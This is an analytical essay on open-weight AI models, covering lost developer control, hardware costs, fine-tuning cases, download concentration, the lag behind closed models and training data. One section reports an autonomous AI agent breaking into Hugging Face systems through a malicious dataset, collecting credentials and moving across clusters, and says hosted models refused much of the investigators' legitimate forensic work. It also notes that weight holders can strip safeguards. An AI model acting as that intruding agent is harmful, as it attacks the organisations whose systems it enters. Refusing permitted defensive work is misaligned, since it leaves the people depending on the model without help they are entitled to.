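A scientist with a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Customers of a hosted model have no such guarantee. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers temporarily lost access to its two most advanced models. Being able to inspect the weights matters most to researchers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some work on how models produce their answers requires direct access to the weights,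 which an API doesn't provide.

Renting has advantages too. API customers pay only for what they use, and the provider maintains the chips and fixes faults. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models, the most common answer was infrastructure and computing costs, at 27 per cent. Only 17 per cent said that the models weren't good enough. Half of the developers used both open and closed models.

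### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit how many requests each customer sends, cut customers off, improve the safeguards and retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses all of these options for any copy that someone downloads. It can't recall that copy, and if it publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches only the people who choose to install it.

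People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The developer's safety tests are therefore weak evidence of how modified versions behave, and the developer may not know those versions exist. Tse and colleagues add that developers can't ensure that downloaded models label their output as AI-generated. Their list of what developers lose is more persuasive because Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases its own leading models as open weights, helped write it.

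Toh and Jain conclude that publishing the weights of a frontier model gives up every safety measure available after release, which is their main reason for opposing such releases. This is true of copies people run on their own machines. But many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor users and cut them off, so control over those users passes from the developer to the host. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. That protection weakens as chips improve and people compress the models.

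### When hosted models refused to help

Controls on hosted models can also obstruct legitimate users. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a company machine, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To find out what it had done, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

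Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that staff first sent the attack data to frontier models through commercial APIs. The data contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers. They completed work in hours that would usually take days, without sending the attack data or any credentials to another company.

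Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had "refused a large part of that work". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the copy of GLM-5.2 was a compressed version from Nvidia. So the investigators benefited both from being able to run the model privately and from Nvidia's freedom to compress and redistribute it.

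The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model of their own, but it doesn't settle whether open weights make attacks more or less harmful overall. When Hugging Face published its statement, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI later said a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the attack. Another attacker could use GLM-5.2 as freely as Hugging Face did. Providers could also partly solve the problem by relaxing safeguards for security teams they have vetted, although those teams would still have to send them the data. Hugging Face says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run in-house before an attack happens.

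### How much hardware does a very large model need?

Hugging Face had the chips and staff to run a large model at short notice, but most organisations don't. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each is stored in 4 bits, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least eighteen of them just to hold the weights.

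The 4-bit assumption is correct. Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*, lists the weights as MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Moonshot used this format during post-training so the model could adjust to the lower precision. Thunder Compute, a chip rental company, notes that Moonshot released no higher-precision version. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes and need seventy H100s.

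The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, somewhat larger than the calculation suggests, because MXFP4 also stores a shared scaling factor for each small block of weights, and some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits. This raises the minimum to twenty H100s. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the owner needs three servers, which have 1,920 gigabytes of memory in total. That leaves about 360 gigabytes for the temporary data the model keeps for each conversation. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, and fewer people can use it at the same time when their conversations are long, because longer conversations take up more of this memory.

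Kimi K3 uses only a minority of its weights for each token. Most of the model is divided into 896 groups of weights, called "experts", and each token uses 16 of them. Together with the shared parts of the model, that makes 104 billion parameters per token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but reduces the memory needed much less, because the next token may need different experts.

Newer hardware makes Kimi K3 easier to run. Dell lists one of its servers with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible with the model, and NVIDIA tested it on eight of its similar GB300 chips. Eight chips of either type have more than 2 terabytes of memory, so Thunder Compute's statement that the model can't fit on any single server applies only to older or smaller servers. The company correctly adds that older chips such as the H100 can store the 4-bit weights but must convert them to a higher precision before calculating,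 so they miss the speed gains of the newer chips.

If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the 24 chips in three servers would cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year. The bill would be the same whether ten doctors or ten thousand used the model. A hosting company can spread that cost over many customers, so an organisation with few users will usually find an API cheaper.

Compression can also cut the cost. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the model at about 2.5 bits per weight. At that size the weights would take roughly 875 gigabytes, which would fit on the eight-chip H200 server that can hold K2-Horizon. But rounding the weights this coarsely can make the answers worse, so a hospital would have to test the compressed model on its own work before relying on it.

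Users can also choose a smaller model. Mozilla compared the best open-weight models for different hardware on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Limiting the choice to models that fit on one server lowered the top score by ten points, and limiting it to models that fit on one chip lowered it by 23. Mozilla presumably had a smaller server in mind than Dell's. In the same edition, from September 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one. For a user with one server, limited hardware therefore mattered more than the lack of access to closed weights.

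| Hardware | What it can run | Who can typically afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Three H100 servers or one B300 server | Kimi K3 as released | Cloud companies, large businesses, governments and well-funded laboratories |
| One H200 server | K2-Horizon, or a heavily compressed Kimi K3 | Large hospitals, universities and medium-sized companies |
| One data-centre chip | Much smaller models | Small companies and research groups |
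| A laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory | Smaller models, often heavily compressed | Professionals and keen hobbyists |

The last column is a rough guide. A new eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a single data-centre chip tens of thousands, and the laptop several thousand. People can also rent any of the larger machines by the hour.

The best model you can run on each budget is improving quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's score on the same index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The laptop ran a heavily compressed copy of the 2026 model, and that copy may be weaker than the score suggests.

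### How far can adaptation go?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. When users asked about subjects that China censors, R1 often avoided the question or repeated the government's position. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained it to answer and released the result as R1 1776.

Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics. The company then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find user prompts about those topics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that Perplexity used only prompts from people who had given permission. The company collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages and, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, fine-tuned the model on questions with curated answers. It doesn't appear to have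 disclosed how much compute this took.

Retraining changed the model's answers considerably. In an example from eWeek, the models were asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original declined to make a forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while the retrained model discussed how China might retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human annotators and AI judges. Perplexity's *R1 1776* also reports that the model reasoned about as well as the original on several benchmarks.

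The retraining mainly shows that a company with the weights can decide what a model says on a subject. Perplexity calls the new model "unbiased", but it wrote the test for evasive answers itself, and someone else could retrain the model to give it a different slant. Other people have already built on Perplexity's version, and its Hugging Face page lists eleven further fine-tuned versions and twelve compressed ones.

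Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, went much further. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a commercial coding model based on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages of training. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on software tasks, with the same tools the model would have in the finished product.

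Cursor trained on Nvidia B300 chips, and the main run used chips in three regions. The company gave no total for the compute, but eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that an executive put the base model's share at about 25 per cent. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for the base model. Besides its own machines, Cursor also relied on Fireworks AI, a hosting company with a commercial agreement with Moonshot, to run the model during reinforcement learning.

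On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. On the public test Terminal-Bench, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The evidence from SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests software repairs in several programming languages, is weaker. Composer 2 scored 73.7 against 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's setup, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup. The largest gain came on the test most similar to Cursor's training tasks, which suits a company selling a coding tool but is little evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

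Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, and the company confirmed the connection only after users found references to Kimi. A developer that releases weights may therefore struggle to find out which products depend on them, even when those products are well known.

### What the weights leave out

Neither company could learn from the weights exactly how the original developer had trained the model. Perplexity could test which questions R1 avoided, but it couldn't look up the training examples that caused this. Cursor could continue training Kimi K2.5 without knowing what Moonshot had put into its pretraining data.

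The quality of the base model also limits what later training can achieve. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, a trained model would succeed more often on its first attempt but gain little when allowed many attempts. Cursor found that both results improved, so its training seems to have enabled the model to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

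But Cursor's other experiments show how much the earlier stages of training matter. The team took a smaller open-weight model, gave three copies different amounts of extra pretraining on code, and put all three through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also performed better afterward. A company can therefore make up for some gaps in the base model, but the more training it has to add, the closer its work comes to pretraining and the more chips it needs.

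Cursor's later models illustrate this. Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi base, and 85 per cent of its compute went on Cursor's own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor decided to train the next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much compute. The partnership gave Cursor access to Colossus 2, a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100s. SpaceX then bought Cursor, which described access to SpaceX's chips as a main benefit of the deal (Cursor, 2026).

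Other companies may prefer to keep adapting open models, but they will still depend on somebody else to train the next base model. If Moonshot had stopped publishing weights, Cursor could have kept using Kimi K2.5 indefinitely, but it would have needed another developer's release or its own large cluster to get a better base model.

### Which powers do released weights transfer?

Released weights let many more people run a model. Those able to run Kimi K3 are mostly organisations with a large server or the money to rent one, while hospitals, small companies and individuals can run smaller models. Released weights most benefit users who need privacy or can't risk losing access. A hosted model may be just as useful for someone who only wants good answers at a low price.

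Releasing a model's weights also gives other organisations the power to adapt it, which is the biggest difference from API access. Perplexity changed how a large model handled sensitive subjects, and Cursor turned one into a competitive coding product. Both had technical staff and access to many chips. Organisations with fewer resources can still fine-tune smaller models or use versions that others have adapted.

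Releasing weights is largely cosmetic for building the next frontier model. A company that already has a large cluster can save time by starting from an open model or training on its outputs. Composer 2 shows that an adapted model can approach the frontier in one field. But training a general-purpose successor takes data, methods and computing power that the weights don't provide. When Cursor wanted to train one, it turned to a company with one of the world's largest clusters.

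When a developer releases a model's weights, most of its power to decide who gets access passes to the many people and companies that hold copies. Each person who downloads the weights controls access to their own copy, and hosting companies decide whom they serve. Moonshot can still use its licence to restrict large companies that resell Kimi K3, but it can't stop a hospital that already has a copy from running it. The release doesn't give that hospital any say over who may use the models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers.

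## Who gained influence from past open releases?

Companies have been releasing the weights of strong generative models since 2022, long enough to see what the recipients did with them. The image generator Stable Diffusion and the language models LLaMA, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were especially important releases. Each gave many more people a good model to run and adapt, but it is much harder to find anyone who became a frontier developer because of the weights.

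### Four releases, before and after

| Release | What came out | What stayed private | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Weights and code; the training images came from a public list of links | Very little | Commercial use allowed, with some banned uses |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Weights (for approved researchers, until they leaked), code for running the model, a paper | Training code and the prepared training data | Non-commercial research only |
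| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Weights, six smaller models, a paper on the method | Training data and training code | MIT, which allows almost any use |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Weights, a technical report, some training software | Training data | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large hosts |

Before Stable Diffusion, people who wanted images of similar quality had to use a service such as DALL-E 2, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Stable Diffusion, from the London start-up Stability AI and academic researchers in Germany, could run on a gaming PC. Users soon made add-ons for particular artistic styles with LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models of this type went from under 1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face to 20 per cent in about a year,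 as thousands of people published their own versions.

Hardly any of those people could have trained the base model, and an image generator isn't a general-purpose frontier model. Several of Stable Diffusion's creators founded Black Forest Labs, which trained leading image models from scratch. They already knew how to build such a model and didn't need anyone to publish the weights.

Developers could download large language models such as BLOOM before LLaMA was released, but LLaMA was better for its size, and a compressed copy of its smallest version ran on a laptop. Within weeks of the release, a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples that it generated with an OpenAI model. The licence barred commercial use, so companies could not legally sell products built on a LLaMA model until Llama 2 came out in July 2023.

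Two companies with links to LLaMA later trained competitive models from scratch. Mistral, in Paris, was co-founded by two researchers who had worked on LLaMA, and it released its first model in September 2023. DeepSeek's first general language model, released in late 2023, largely followed LLaMA's architecture. But Meta had described that architecture in a public paper, so DeepSeek could have copied it without the weights. Mistral had also raised about €105 million, and DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already owned thousands of Nvidia chips.

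DeepSeek's R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had offered one since September 2024 but hid its full reasoning from users. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning and published its method. The release also included six smaller models, which were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so people without a large server could use some of R1's abilities. Microsoft and Amazon put R1 on their clouds within two weeks of its release.

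R1 had more downloads than any other model published between August 2024 and August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, but that doesn't prove people relied on it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. That is an exaggeration, since Perplexity thought R1 worth retraining, but serious commercial use of open models does seem to have come later.

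Moonshot's Kimi K2, released six months after R1, had an architecture similar to that of R1's base model. Moonshot was already training its own models, though, so R1's release didn't add a new developer. Copying the recipe also still took a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is twice as much as K2-Horizon's pretraining, or around 40 years on a single eight-chip server.

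Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Releasing the weights let other companies serve K3 from their own data centres. Those companies gained a product they hadn't paid to train, while Moonshot reached users it couldn't have served itself and, through its licence, gained a claim on the largest hosts.

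The K3 release also gave laboratories with clusters three tools from Moonshot's training infrastructure, published alongside the weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The release is less than five months old, so it is too early to say whether anyone will use the tools to build a frontier model. American rivals also dispute how Moonshot built K3, accusing it of distilling their models. Cursor comes closest to being a recipient of an open release that became a frontier developer, but it built on K3's predecessor, K2.5, and needed SpaceX's chips before it could train from scratch.

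Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have gained more from published designs and experienced staff than from released weights when building frontier models. A paper alone would have given DeepSeek most of what it took from LLaMA. All three companies also had enough money for chips, which no release could have supplied.

### Counting two billion downloads

Four cases can't show who gained across thousands of smaller releases. Longpre and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025.

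Raw download counts are misleading because software often fetches models automatically. For instance, the serving engine vLLM downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers run their automated tests. The team therefore counted only one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4 per cent of downloads. For most comparisons, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, reasoning that people who use models have usually switched to newer ones by then. Human annotators recorded details such as training data for 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads.

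They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which competition regulators apply to ordinary markets. If four developers had 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of downloads, the index would be 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and it would rise to 0.38 if the largest developer absorbed the smallest. A single developer with every download would score 1, and a hundred equal developers would score 0.01. Squaring gives most weight to the largest developers, so they also calculated the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all developers.

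In 2021 the index was around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (Countries always score at least as high, because a country's share combines those of its developers.) Both figures then fell, most steeply in early 2024, and started to rise again in 2025.

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta and OpenAI together | 40–60% | Marginal |
| All companies | 69% | 37% |
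| Individuals with no affiliation | 17% | 39% |
| Models with disclosed and available training data | 79.3% | 39% |

Chinese companies account for much of the renewed concentration. Among models published in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14 per cent of downloads. China as a whole had 17.1 per cent, just ahead of the United States with 15.8 per cent. The national comparison is uncertain because nearly 58 per cent of downloads were of models from unaffiliated individuals or from international and online groups, which the researchers didn't assign to any country. If a modest number of them were American, the United States would be ahead.

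Many of those downloads went through intermediaries, which compress base models or convert them to other formats instead of training their own. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22 per cent of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek's own page. The team counted downloads of repackaged DeepSeek models under the repackager, so this count understates how many people use DeepSeek's work. The team also made a second count that credits the original developer.

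Longpre and colleagues compare the intermediaries to cloud providers, because they influence which models ordinary users can run. This influence is real but easy to lose, because compressing a model costs very little compared with training one. If lmstudio-community stopped tomorrow, another group could take over within days, while nobody could replace DeepSeek that quickly.

The fall in data disclosure from 79.3 to 39 per cent matters more for the power to build. Part of the fall comes from a change in what people download. In the early years, the most popular models were small, such as Google's BERT, which helps software search and classify text. More recent downloads include many text generators, whose developers often treat the data as a commercial secret. Whatever the cause, outsiders can run but can't rebuild a growing share of the models in use. In 2025, for the first time, models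 with undisclosed data had more downloads than those with open data.

Most people kept downloading small models. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few well-equipped users pulled up the average, while the typical download would still run on a laptop.

Downloads are a poor measure of influence. A hosting company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts the same as a hobbyist who tries it for ten minutes. Longpre and colleagues accept that downloads are at best a proxy, suitable for broad trends but not precise shares. Their data also ends almost a year before Kimi K3.

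The Hugging Face shares cover only open models. Google and OpenAI lost share there while they were selling their best models through APIs, so their smaller shares don't mean they became less powerful. Longpre and colleagues cite research that puts closed models at 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. The companies that first dominated the open-model market mostly moved to the more profitable market for closed models.

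### From download to product

Surveys can measure actual use more directly. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData, working with Mozilla, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. But only 51 per cent of the open-model users had one in a product that customers use, compared with 63 per cent of the closed-model users.

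The 12-point difference makes open models look less successful than they are, because it leaves out how many developers use each kind. Multiplying the figures shows that about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed had an open model in production and about 45 per cent had a closed one.

Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models was 54 per cent in small businesses and 73 per cent in large enterprises, while the rate for open models was between 53 and 57 per cent regardless of company size. SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise can't be the obstacle, since large companies have both, and blames weak tools for hosting, updating and scaling open models.

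That explanation fits developers' complaints, but it is just as plausible that large companies choose closed models because they often need security certifications and a supplier to hold responsible when something breaks. Mozilla notes that closed providers include certifications and privacy guarantees as standard, so a large company might choose a closed model even if the tools for open ones were excellent. The survey also counts developers, not how much each model is used, so a small experiment with a few customers counts as much as a product with millions.

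Traffic figures avoid that problem but have a worse one. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, publishes how many requests pass through it. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of that month's top ten models by tokens processed had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

OpenRouter's rankings don't count what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but rejected it because its users and selection of models are limited, and because the figures lean towards models with no API elsewhere. Developers also use a marketplace mainly to compare hosts, which is possible only when several hosts can offer the same model. So OpenRouter's data is good evidence of which open models developers prefer, but very weak evidence of how open models compare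 with closed ones.

Hosting companies, however, have clearly gained. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks AI alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is from the summer, while OpenAI's is from the spring and excludes direct use of ChatGPT. Even so, running other companies' open models has become a large business that requires many chips.

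### How far behind are open models?

The value of a released model also depends on how far it trails the best closed one. Researchers usually express this gap as the time between a closed model first reaching a given test score and the open model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so users who can't or won't use Chinese models faced almost twice the delay.

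The delay depends heavily on the date chosen. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't follow a steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

Averaging over time removes some of this noise. Epoch AI found that the delay averaged four months from January to May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes was slightly longer than in October 2025. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks a model can complete and got about 4.4 months.

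The measured delay also depends on which skills are tested. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a trend line through the scores on one popular combined index and found that the delay would shrink to zero on that date. He didn't believe this result, and when he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average delay was almost flat at just under five months. His scepticism was sensible, since Raschka measured a delay of 93 days on 3 December.

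Open models have done best at coding, which has a large market and produces answers that software can check. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a public ranking for building web pages, in which developers vote without knowing which model they are judging. But it was well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional work graded by experts. Open models can also lag at finding information in very long texts. On one test of this, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 per cent.

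The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at the time, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a delay of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a delay of about seven months on a test of whether models can understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A likely reason is that developers with fewer chips concentrate on the skills that sell best and leave the rest for later, though none of these measurements can confirm it.

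All of these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind what OpenAI or Anthropic can use internally. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each benchmark belongs to a particular era and that the same set should not be used to judge every generation of models. If open and closed models both score near the maximum on an old test, the gap will seem closed even if it remains wide on harder work.

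A delay of three or four months makes little difference to most users. A hospital that summarises patient records would hardly notice it, but six months might be far too long for a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest closed models.

### What happens when the releaser changes its mind?

People who depend on open models need someone to keep releasing them. Meta had been the most prominent Western releaser since 2023, but the past year at Meta shows how quickly that can change.

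In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since reorganising its AI work, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow. *Life After Llama* reported that the decision worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

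Meta returned to open releases four months later, on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops, under a free licence. It also promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and that the United States needed open models to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). Patience offers a more commercial explanation, that the releases are a way for Meta to reach users on hardware it doesn't control.

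On 15 October, Meta released the open-weight model it had promised. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters and a licence with "limited commercial terms". Lambert (2026) explained in a lecture that month, *Open Language Models*, that companies selling access to the model need a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million, much as they do with Kimi K3. By then Meta also had a better model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

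Within about six months, Meta went from releasing its models openly to keeping them closed, and then to openly releasing its second-best model. Developers who had built on Llama had no part in these decisions. They kept every version they had downloaded, but those versions fell further behind newer models while the developers waited.

Other companies have also changed their terms. Willison noted that Moonshot gave K3 a stricter licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but Lambert reports that for GLM-5.3 it requires companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to go through a security review. Google stated in its terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models that it might restrict use remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Lambert adds that developers have mostly ignored rules about displaying a model's name.

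A releaser that hosts its own open model has limited control over prices, because other companies can host the model too. DeepSeek raised its output price by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026, the first such increase for an open model by Mozilla's count. Customers who disliked the increase could look for another host or run the model themselves.

Having other developers that release open models is the best protection for users when one developer stops. When Meta switched to closed models in April, Llama users could move to Qwen, GLM or Kimi, and companies that had never used Llama lost almost nothing. This protection is weaker for the most capable models, because so many come from a few Chinese companies, and one government's decision could affect them all. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Chinese government could also tell its developers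 to stop publishing weights. Existing copies would keep working, but users would then depend on companies such as Meta and Amazon, whose best open models were already about three months behind Moonshot's.

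## Would open training data let others build a frontier model?

People who rely on downloaded weights would need data to train the next model themselves, and Longpre and colleagues found that developers increasingly keep their data private. More open data would help some laboratories a great deal, but the data that seems to matter most at the frontier is the hardest to publish.

### Six kinds of training data

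| Kind of data | Can the holder publish it? | What it costs | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Often, at some legal risk | Free to download, expensive to clean | Anyone with enough storage |
| Licensed archives | Rarely, because the licence forbids it | Up to tens of millions of dollars a year | Publishers, platforms and the developers that pay them |
| Human feedback and expert-written tasks | Yes, if contracts and privacy allow | Wages, which are high for doctors or lawyers | Developers and their contractors |
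| Practice environments | Yes, since they are software | Engineers' time and compute | Developers and specialist start-ups |
| Records of users' interactions | Almost never, for privacy reasons | Little extra for a company with many users | Companies that run popular apps |
| Outputs of stronger models | Usually, though the provider's terms may ban training on them | API fees or chip time | Anyone with access to the model |

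Web text is easy to get, but most of it isn't very good. The K2 Team graded 6.75 trillion tokens from 7.75 billion web documents and put only about 15 per cent in the top tier. Archives are better edited but cost more. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

A practice environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. It might contain a program with a bug and tests that show whether the model has fixed it. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year.

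User records show what people ask for and where a model fails them. In 2025 Cursor retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, rewarding suggestions that users accepted. It reported that the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If Cursor had published those user records, they would have helped a rival less than they helped Cursor, because they showed how users reacted to Cursor's own model.

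Developers can also use compute to generate training data. *K2-Horizon* used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to generate 800 billion tokens of solutions to maths problems. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so this took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. Anyone who downloads the solutions avoids repeating that computation.

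### Describing data, publishing it and having the right to use it

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. A newspaper may learn from this summary that a developer used its website, and can then complain or sue. But it can't tell how many of its articles the developer used, and a rival can't train a model on a summary. Nobel and colleagues criticise the EU for not requiring open developers to provide the datasets themselves.

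Outsiders can search published training data for particular texts. If they also have the training code and a cluster, they can repeat the training. Even K2-Horizon's data release is incomplete, because for the later stages of training the K2 Team released only the software that generates the data. A laboratory that runs this software will need access to large models such as Kimi K3, and will get similar but not identical data.

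Having a description or a copy of training data doesn't give anyone permission to train on it. The K2 Team released its web text under a free licence, but most of the people who wrote the original pages never agreed to it. A company can also get permission to train on data without publishing it. Amazon's deal with the New York Times lets Amazon train on the newspaper's articles, but doesn't let anyone else do so.

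A competitor needs the data, permission to use it (or a willingness to risk a lawsuit) and chips. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model from a Korean developer that had chips and took about 70 per cent of its 12.5-trillion-token pretraining corpus from Nemotron, a data collection that Nvidia publishes. This is the clearest case of open data helping another company build a large model. Publishing the data also suits Nvidia, which sells the chips for training on it.

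### What fully open models have achieved

Models released together with their data are the best test of what open data can do. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) avoided the copyright problem by collecting 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two small Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of compute and plenty of unlicensed text. But Llama 2 was nearly two years old by then, and newer models of that size were much better.

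*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger attempt by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, using up to 4,096 chips. The team respected robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect. If a site had opted out by January 2025, they also removed its pages from copies of the web made years earlier. During training they left some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model never learned a whole passage word for word. It couldn't recite even passages it had seen 128 times.

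Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3*, says that training and evaluating the original 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This figure excludes earlier research and the extra training that produced version 3.1.

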